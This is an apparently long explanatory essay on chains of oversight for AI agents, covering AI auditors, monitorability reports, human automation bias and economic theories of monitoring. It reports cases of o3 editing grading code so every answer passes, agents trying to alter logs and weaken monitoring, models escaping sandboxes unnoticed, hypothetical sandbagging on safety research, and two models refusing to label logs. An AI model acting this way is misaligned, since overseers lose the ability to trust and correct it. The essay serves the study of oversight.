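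The analysis agents' reports ran to well over a thousand pages, many of them hard to follow, and the investigators lacked the time to read and use much of the analysis from three of their twelve searches. Using AI therefore gave them a new reading problem, but one thousands of times smaller than reading the original two billion words. Wijk and colleagues say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. However, the investigators lacked direct knowledge of the evidence behind many of the statements in the reports.

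The checks that worked best used evidence that the analyst had not selected. For example, the transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from clues such as a displayed clock. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions. Estimates based directly on a clue were correct to within seconds, and estimates for actions between clues were correct to within a few minutes. The investigators also hid about 139,000 known times and compared each with an estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours. This larger test favoured the method, because known times tend to occur close together.

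Another check concerned missing transcripts. On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. They took 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent look for whoever wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The agent found who wrote three of them, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found who wrote six. The agent had therefore missed half of the writers it could have found, but by either count most of the writers were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI later supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search. When the investigators repeated the check, the agent located the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely source of six more.

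The investigators could use an unreliable analyst because they had chosen the messages at random and needed only a rough answer. A person could also verify each match easily by opening the transcript at the place the agent gave and checking for the message. A claim that an agent was acting in good faith can't be checked this way, because no one place in the transcript would show whether it was true.

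The investigation also depended on OpenAI, which supplied the transcripts, the analysis model and about $400,000 worth of its use, and could remove non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. The three investigators were the last layer of oversight, and they had a working relationship to protect. They admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

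### Auditors tested on known answers

Measuring what an auditor misses requires cases with known answers. METR published a collection of such cases in October 2025, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains logs of AI models working on METR's test tasks, some of which human reviewers labelled for misbehaviour. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. They cite the Hugging Face investigation as the reason such tests matter.

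The tests covered two kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill. When the auditors were set to flag 5% of innocent runs, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

One of the easier cases involved OpenAI's o3 model, which had to build a system for solving programming problems. It noticed that it shared some code with the grading program, and edited that code so every answer would pass. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now accept every submission. Every auditor agreed with the human reviewers that this was reward hacking. An agent that cheated without describing its plan would be harder to catch.

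The sandbagging figure has a different weakness. Researchers made most of the examples by telling a model to sabotage its work and then deleting that instruction from its reasoning. They therefore know that these examples are sandbagging, but a model told to underperform may leave different traces from one that does so without being told.

Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a differently worded prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's prompt almost unchanged so that the results would be comparable. An open refusal is one of the least worrying ways an auditor can fail, because the people overseeing it know immediately that the log has not been checked.

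### What the error rates mean for a million runs

When misconduct is rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most of an auditor's flags false. If a company's agents complete a million runs and one in 1,000 is bad, there are 1,000 bad runs and 999,000 innocent ones. An auditor that catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones would flag 800 bad runs and 49,950 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 63 would be real. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to check all 50,750.

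The obvious remedy is to add a second AI auditor, but the result depends on what that auditor reads. The table is based on the assumption that both auditors have the same error rates and that their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Bad runs caught, of 1,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 800 | 49,950 |
| The other auditor rereads the flagged runs, and both must agree | 640 | about 2,500 |
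| Both read every run, and either can raise a flag | 960 | about 97,400 |

Having a second auditor reread the flagged runs removes 95% of the false alarms, but it cannot recover any of the 200 bad runs that the first auditor passed, and it wrongly clears another 160. Having both auditors read every run catches most of the missed runs but nearly doubles the false alarms. Real gains are likely to be smaller because different language models often make the same mistakes. If half of the false alarms also misled the second auditor, about 25,000 would remain.

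Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. The estimates work best when the behaviour is fairly common. In the example, a company could estimate the number of bad runs by subtracting the false alarms it expects. But if it assumed a false alarm rate of 5% and the true rate were 5.1%, it would estimate about 2,300 bad runs instead of 1,000. If the true rate were 4.9%, it would estimate none. Had 10% of the runs been bad, the same 0.1-percentage-point error would change the estimate only from 100,000 to about 101,000.

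The base rate also explains why false alarms were not the main difficulty in the Hugging Face investigation. If 700 of 1,300 transcripts are bad, an auditor with the same error rates catches 560 of them and raises only 30 false alarms. Unlike a company that monitors everyday work, the investigators already knew that something had gone badly wrong and where to look. Their harder task was to establish what had happened and why.

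### When agents work against their monitors

The arithmetic above assumes that agents don't interfere with the auditors, but some have tried to. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. Their written reasoning stayed transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had managed to tamper with it. An overseer who compared the reasoning with the logs would therefore have had a good chance of noticing the attempts.

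The agents' motive matters more for judging the model than for designing a monitor. A monitor that an agent can switch off fails whether the agent is hiding something or only trying to finish a job, so the agent should not be able to change it.

Deliberately poor work would be much harder to see in any one record. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of difficult coding tasks when it does its best, but only 15% when the tasks belong to safety research, because it holds back without saying so. It fails at least 80% of the tasks either way, so a single deliberate failure would not stand out.

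Another monitor reading each run separately would probably miss the difference too, but comparing averages could reveal it. If a company gave the model 1,000 items described as safety research and 1,000 similar ones described as ordinary work, the model would complete about 150 of the first and 200 of the second, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. But someone would have to think to make the comparison, and the model would have to believe both descriptions.

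Such a model would be a particular problem as an auditor, because auditing other models is safety research. Unlike the two Claude models that openly refused to label the logs, it would produce reports that looked complete.

### Is monitoring getting harder?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, published two reports in 2026 on whether these methods will keep working. For the May report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and other organisations. They concluded that oversight depends on properties of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers act. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says existing techniques largely work well for now. But developers do not routinely track many of the properties these techniques need, so some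 could erode unnoticed.

The most useful of these properties is that models reason in text that people and other models can read. If a model can solve hard problems without writing anything down, a monitor has less evidence to examine. The December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that effective monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

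凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models do this without being told to.

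In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while an AI monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model, whose developer AISI did not name. But the version of Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release one without its usual safeguards. It also refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

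Monitoring can also change the behaviour it is meant to reveal, which fits von Foerster's argument that observers belong to the system they observe. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them they were being monitored. If monitoring shortens the reasoning, a second monitor reading the same text cannot restore what is missing. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, though this does not prove that it behaved differently as a result.

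A further layer is therefore more useful if it draws on different evidence. The May report advises developers to use several kinds of monitoring at once, and to keep the most informative sources out of training so that they remain independent checks. A model rewarded in training for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to produce it without changing its conduct. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions, along with safeguards such as blocking suspicious outputs, would be enough to prevent harm if readable reasoning disappeared. Jordan Taylor, the lead author, suggests that researchers investigate which monitoring methods are likely to fail together. Taylor described current oversight in a personal note as "Not great, not terrible", and thinks that deliberate misconduct can usually be caught today.

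### Who tests the monitors?

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. Yet AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. When AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by running it on examples that people had identified. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. This is sensible, and the estimate of misses may itself be too low, because it relies on the examples people managed to find.

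A company that tests its own monitors has an interest in the result. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer to test specific claims about its monitors, including that they cover every place where the company uses agents internally, would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and are themselves trustworthy. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot.

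Evaluators can test coverage by comparing a list of running agents with a list of monitored ones, and they can test detection by staging misconduct and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. Trust is harder to establish, because a monitor could report every staged incident and still not report a real one, particularly if it could distinguish the two or if the agent involved were another copy of the monitor.

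## Can people be the last layer?

People can have final authority over a chain of AI overseers, but this does not make them good at finding its mistakes. In experiments, doctors often accepted wrong advice from AI systems, and relying on such systems may also erode the skills people need to check them. People could also keep the job of deciding what counts as a mistake, and the evidence casts much less doubt on their ability to do that.

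### What a final overseer needs

Suppose a city uses AI to find housing benefit payments that it should stop, and a caseworker has to approve each proposal. The caseworker needs information, including the tenant's own documents, because an AI summary may omit the one that matters. The caseworker also needs to understand both the benefit rules and the mistakes the AI tends to make. Each proposal needs enough time, and reviewing 200 in an eight-hour day leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. The caseworker must also have the power to keep a payment going and the independence to do so without losing a bonus or promotion that depends on how many payments stop.

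An arrangement can supply some of these and not others. The Etzionis' off switch gives a person power but not the information to use it well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real way to do it.

In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the caseworker's approval is control, because it comes before the payment stops. A later review of past decisions, or a tenant's appeal, is oversight. Oversight after the event protects people only if someone can undo the damage. The city can repay the missing benefit, but by then the tenant may have lost their home.

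Manheim and Homewood also describe nominal approval, where a person ticks a box in a process that wasn't designed to act on a refusal. Adding a second approver may not help. They point out that further review can catch what one reviewer missed, but not a kind of failure that the reviewers don't understand well enough to recognise.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

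- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, though someone could lose their freedom because of a false match in those fields.

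None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

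Article 14's list covers information, understanding and power, but it does not mention time or independence. It also requires that people be able to notice problems, which is weaker than requiring evidence that they do. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a commentary from July 2026, argues that the rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer.

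### The ironies of automation

Long before language models existed, psychologists questioned whether people could supervise automatic systems. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer ran the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong. The designers had automated the work because they considered people unreliable, but they left people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

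Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator who then spends a long time watching a machine may become an inexperienced one. An operator who takes over will also need more skill than usual, since something has probably gone wrong.

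Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to respond suddenly to an alarm has not had time to do this.

Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, which led her to ask "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". This is the regress argument in a factory control room. She argued that operators will not monitor an automatic system well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

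Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training. She also worried that plants were relying on supervisors who had learned by running the process manually, and that the next generation would lack those skills. She based her argument on earlier research rather than a new experiment, and a chemical plant differs from a language model in many ways. But the same concern applies to a software company whose senior engineers learned to program before AI wrote most of the code.

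### Do doctors notice wrong advice?

Medicine provides some of the best recent evidence on human overseers, because researchers can compare a doctor's decision with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right assessment 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

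Those figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals that did make that comparison. Correct AI advice made a correct decision much more likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below its starting level. The professionals who saw incorrect advice were therefore abandoning correct judgements they would otherwise have made, as well as failing to catch the AI's errors.

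Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to avoid it. Sánchez reports a trial in which erroneous advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. This raises a difficulty for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies partly on overseers remaining aware of the bias. The 2026 amendments also softened the Act's separate duty on training, so companies must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level.

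A person who makes the final decision can also fail to use good advice. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning on written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians decided what to ask the model and which of its answers to believe, and much of its accuracy was lost in the process. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial on patient-care tasks that found a modest improvement with GPT-4.

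Human oversight worked better in a randomised cardiology trial. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported details, in 6.5% of responses from the model AMIE. The researchers report that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified its hallucinations, and that combining the cardiologists with the model led to fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it omits any hallucinations they missed.

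### Do overseers lose their skills?

The evidence on skill loss is weaker and more mixed than that on automation bias. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the doctors began using AI routinely, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A simple comparison like this can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

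*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
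|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Their unassisted performance afterwards was not clearly better or worse than before. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but the doctors do not seem to have learned much from the AI.

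The fall in the first study was equivalent to a 27% reduction in the odds (the ratio of examinations that found something to those that didn't). The Norwegian results are compatible with a reduction of up to 24% for experienced doctors and 21% for inexperienced ones. They are therefore evidence against a loss as large as the first study's, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could not have shown a loss of skill in finding the smallest adenomas. An earlier trial found that much of AI's benefit came from small adenomas. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

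Neither study tests a job in which AI does the whole task. The doctors still steered the instrument and watched the screen while the software marked possible polyps, so they kept practising most of their skills. A programmer who approves an agent's finished code gets much less practice at writing code.

### Oversight changes the overseer

These findings illustrate von Foerster's point that an observer belongs to the system observed. An overseer's ability to find errors depends on what the overseen system has been doing, so a designer cannot treat it as a fixed number in a calculation. People learn to trust a system that is usually right, and they get less practice when it does their work for them.

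A better AI system can produce worse results if its overseer becomes less vigilant. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 5% of cases and its overseer misses 20% of them, so 1% of cases end badly. A new version makes mistakes in only 2% of cases, but if the overseer trusts it more and misses 60% of them, 1.2% of cases end badly. The overseer would have to miss more than 50% of the new version's mistakes for the results to be worse than before, so a moderate loss of vigilance would still leave people better off.

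*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make the problem worse. A person using an agent has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent keeps asking for permission to continue, and users develop "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

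They summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". This is slightly inaccurate, because much of the evidence they cite concerns people who handed over the underlying work, not people who checked it carefully. Someone who reviews every proposal thoroughly at least gets practice at reviewing. The distinction suggests that overseers need to keep doing some of the original work as well as checking it.

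Their most worrying suggestion is a feedback loop through training:

1. A tired overseer approves plans quickly, as long as they read well.
2. The developer treats each approval as a sign of success and uses it to train the agent.
3. The agent learns to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Those plans make it even easier to approve without thinking.

Nobody has to intend this result. It is the kind of circular control that Glanville found in the thermostat. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop, and their paper is a review and argument, not an experiment. They suggest detecting it by checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseers show signs of fatigue.

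### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, mostly adapted from research on automation and human–computer interaction. The evidence for them is uneven.

One approach is to ask people for fewer and better-chosen decisions. An agent could work freely within set limits, then present completed work for review instead of asking about every step. The best support comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews. Two radiologists normally read each woman's scans. With AI support, the reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that most women's scans had only one human reader. Detection still rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women.

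The trial also counted cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, an outcome that does not depend on the AI or the radiologist noticing anything. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the extra detections did not come with more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and it tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show that radiologists became more attentive. Few companies that supervise AI agents have an equally independent measure of what they missed. They also need to choose well which cases people review, because an AI auditor that raises dozens of false alarms for every real problem would use up the attention they had saved.

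Another proposal is to test human overseers with planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. An overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. If a caseworker caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably be between about 45% and 75%. That estimate is imprecise, but far better than assuming the caseworker catches every error. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. The city could reduce this risk by telling caseworkers about the tests and revealing each planted error afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues offer no trial results for canaries in overseeing AI agents. They also warn that employers could misuse the scores to monitor their staff.

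Practice without AI is the oldest remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulators if that was impractical. The World Economic Forum commentary proposes something similar for lawyers and other professionals, by analogy with pilots who regularly fly without autopilot. This is sensible, but neither colonoscopy study tested it. Inexperienced doctors in Norway also found polyps in a larger share of patients with AI than without it, so practising without AI on real patients could mean missing some. A simulator avoids that risk, although, as Bainbridge noted, nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

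The last approach is to make an AI system's claims easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations from the AI do not consistently reduce this automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and longer reasoning by the model did not restore it.

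A claim is easier to check if it points to something outside the AI's own account. One cardiologist in the AMIE trial objected that the model had reported a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not explicitly mention. Anyone with the report could verify that objection. This may help explain why oversight worked well in that trial, although the researchers did not test checkability separately.

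### Finding errors and deciding what counts as one

People usually use "oversight" to mean two jobs together. The caseworker has been doing one of them, looking for proposals that break the city's rules. Someone else, perhaps the elected council, does the other, deciding what the rules should be and how many tenants the city may wrongly cut off to catch one false claim.

The evidence on automation bias, fatigue and skill loss mainly casts doubt on people's ability to find errors. This work requires attention to a long series of cases, most of them unremarkable, and the AI may be better at it than the person. Where machines can find errors more reliably, as in checking a mathematical proof, requiring a person to do it may only add mistakes.

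Setting the standard depends less on sustained attention. A council can spend months and several meetings on the decision, hear from tenants and change its mind later, so it matters little if attention fades over half an hour. Even if AI became more accurate, someone would still have to choose the goal.

But people may not do this job reliably. Bainbridge saw that operators who cannot check a computer's decisions in detail can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. She doubted they could do even that if the computer had been brought in because human judgement was inadequate. Training can also change the standard unintentionally. If a developer treats approvals as the definition of good work, a tired overseer who approves everything misses errors and also sets the standard for training. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of conversations with Claude in which some users' beliefs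 or values drifted away from reality, though those users rated the conversations favourably.

The council also needs someone who can recognise a wrongly stopped payment. It can write a rule without reading case files, but it can't know whether the rule works without such a person. If nobody at the city can still recognise these errors, the council will keep its authority but have no way of learning that tenants are losing their homes by mistake.

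## Can checkers that answer to one another avoid a single point of failure?

The city council in the benefits example isn't the last layer, because residents can vote it out. Economists have studied many such arrangements, in which the chain of overseers leads back to the people it started with. A circle like this can avoid a single point of failure if each checker has a reason to report what it finds, and if no shared fault or private deal can keep them all from reporting a problem. The second condition is especially hard to meet with AI, because a hundred checkers may be copies of one model and so share its faults.

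### Who pays the monitor?

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz describe two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man lifted, so each is tempted to leave more of the work to the other. A monitor can watch them, but the monitor may also be lazy. Alchian and Demsetz propose paying the workers an agreed wage and letting the monitor keep whatever is left.

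Suppose the crew earns $1,000 a day, of which $900 goes to wages and the monitor keeps the remaining $100. If careless monitoring lets earnings fall to $950, the monitor's income drops by half, so the monitor has a reason to pay attention even if nobody is watching the monitor.

This works only for losses that fall on whoever runs the monitor. A company that runs both an AI agent and its monitor loses money if the agent wastes computing time. But if the agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the stranger bears much of the damage unless a court makes the company pay.

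Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, raises another objection. If the monitor owns the business, they pay the worker out of their own pocket after the work is finished. Unless the two expect to deal with each other again, the owner does better by neither verifying the work nor paying for it.

### Guards in a circle

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) imagines three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, which closes the circle in the way the cyberneticians favoured. Hurwicz says the circle succeeds if watching makes the watched guard truthful. But that assumes most of what needs explaining, since the circle fails if guard 1 finds guard 3 asleep and says nothing.

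His other examples give more reasons why guards might do their job. Some rules need no guard because a physical device enforces them, as when spikes slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom he calls "intervenors", are honest by conviction and have enough power or respect to make others behave. Voters can also remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption, even though lower officials police those same voters.

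Ambition can sometimes motivate checkers to do their job even when they aren't honest. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed a share on to their own supervisors, so several levels of oversight failed for the same reason. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation that led to arrests. They had more to gain from exposing the scheme than from ignoring it, because the operation protected them from blame and advanced their careers.

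### A test the monitor can't predict

Rahman designs a contract that gives a monitor a reason to check. An owner employs Friday to work and Robinson to check whether Friday is working. Checking takes effort, and only Robinson knows whether he has checked. If he gets the same wage whatever he reports, he has no reason to check. A bonus for reporting that Friday was idle, or for reporting that he worked, would encourage Robinson to give that report whether or not it was true.

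If Friday always works, Robinson can report "worked" every day without looking and always be right. The owner therefore secretly tells Friday to rest on some days and pays Robinson only when his report matches the instruction.

Suppose the owner tells Friday to work on 90% of days, chosen at random, and to rest on the others. Checking costs Robinson effort worth $10. He earns $20 for correctly reporting work and $180 for correctly reporting rest. If Friday follows his instructions, Robinson's daily averages are:

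| Robinson's choice | Pay | Effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and report truthfully | $36 | $10 | $26 |
| Always report "worked" without checking | $18 | $0 | $18 |
| Always report "rested" without checking | $18 | $0 | $18 |

The higher payment for the rarer answer discourages guessing. If both correct answers paid $20, Robinson would gain $18 by always reporting "worked" and only $10 by checking. The payments in Rahman's own example make checking and guessing equally profitable, so an owner who wants Robinson to prefer checking must pay somewhat more, as in the table.

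The owner loses one day's work in ten. Having Friday rest on only one day in 100 would reduce that loss, but a correct report of rest would then have to pay $1,800 to be worth as much on average. Rahman suggests the owner could avoid the lost work by giving Friday a harmless instruction instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. Airport security managers do something similar when they superimpose images of bombs on an inspector's X-ray screen.

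Rahman also has an answer to the regress. Suppose Robinson finds a shortcut. If some possible behaviour by Friday would cause the shortcut to change Robinson's reports, the owner can use that behaviour as a test. If nothing anyone did would cause it to change them, the shortcut is as good as proper checking.

This is a strong argument, but as with any test that uses planted faults, it works only if the monitor can't tell tests from ordinary cases. The owner's secret instructions are also part of the trusted base, because Robinson needs to know that the owner can't change the record afterwards to avoid paying him.

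### When checkers make deals

Rahman's contract fails if Friday tells Robinson each day's instruction. Robinson can then collect his average of $36 without effort, and Friday can rest on days when he should be working because Robinson will report that he worked. Rahman acknowledges this, but points out that the two can also stay silent, and that neither would then have a reason to change course alone.

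Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, doubts that Hurwicz's circle would work, for a similar reason. Each guard indirectly controls the guard who watches them, which makes it easier to strike a deal. Strulovici therefore studies an open chain, in which a new monitor investigates each accusation made by the one before. Even in an open chain, deals between neighbours make truthful monitoring impossible unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit.

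A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a monitor who invents an accusation faces a $1,000 fine. If a second monitor discovers the lie, the first would pay up to $1,000 to keep it hidden, so the reward for exposing it has to be at least $1,000. But this reward tempts the second monitor to invent a discovery. If an investigation exposes such inventions 80% of the time, the fine for them has to be at least $1,250, because 80% of $1,250 is $1,000. The third monitor's reward for exposing the second then has to be at least $1,250.

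Each further step multiplies the reward by 1.25, so it exceeds $9,300 after ten steps and $800,000 after thirty. A chain that long may be very unlikely, but the money has to be available in case it happens. If a monitor far along the chain would have no reason to investigate, the one before it could lie safely, and the same problem would then spread back, one monitor at a time, to the first.

Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically, like Hurwicz's intervenors. The theorem assumes that no monitor has ethical motives. In the theorem, each dispute also goes to the next monitor, but in practice a bank record or a video can sometimes settle it.

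### From a company's accounts to Congress

Company audits in the United States are a real example of a long chain. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Enron collapsed in December 2001, and in July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up this chain:

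1. The company's managers prepare its accounts.
2. An outside audit firm checks them. A committee of directors who are independent of the managers chooses the firm and sets its fee. The firm can't sell the company most kinds of consulting.
3. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms, every year if they audit more than 100 public companies. It examines parts of selected audits.
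4. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, appoints the board's members, approves its rules and budget, and hears appeals against its penalties.
5. Congress sets the SEC's powers and budget, and courts can overturn its decisions.

The chain of oversight then becomes a loop. The Senate confirms SEC commissioners and federal judges, and those judges can strike down laws that Congress passes. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, audits the SEC's accounts. Voters can replace members of Congress, and many voters own shares in the audited companies through their pensions.

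Everyone in this circle is subject to checks that cover only part of their work. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, the board asks whether the auditor tested enough, and the SEC asks whether the board is doing its job. In practice, the checking stops when another level would find too few problems to justify its cost. The system also relies on outside evidence, because a company that invents cash will eventually fail to pay a bill, no matter who approved its accounts.

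Collusion can still defeat this arrangement. The audit firm KPMG hired people from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, then went back over some of that work. Like Robinson, it had learned the answers to the test. Someone inside KPMG exposed the scheme, and in 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over it and over cheating in training exams.

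Protecting overseers from dismissal can help them resist pressure, but too much protection can leave them accountable to no one. Under the original Act, the SEC could remove a board member only for good cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause as well. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Court ruled against this double protection because it left the president unable to hold anyone accountable for the board's conduct.

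The circle is also slow. Congress repaired some of the circle's weaknesses within eight months of Enron's collapse, but employees had already lost their jobs and savings. A similar delay would be much more dangerous if an AI system could cause irreversible harm.

### Many limited AI systems

Some researchers hope to build a comparable circle out of AI systems. In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that very advanced AI was more likely to come from many services with limited tasks than from one general agent. One service might design a bridge, another calculate the loads and a third look for flaws, and none would need control of the whole project. Drexler thought developers could make collusion difficult by using systems with different knowledge and roles, and by limiting what they could remember or say to one another.

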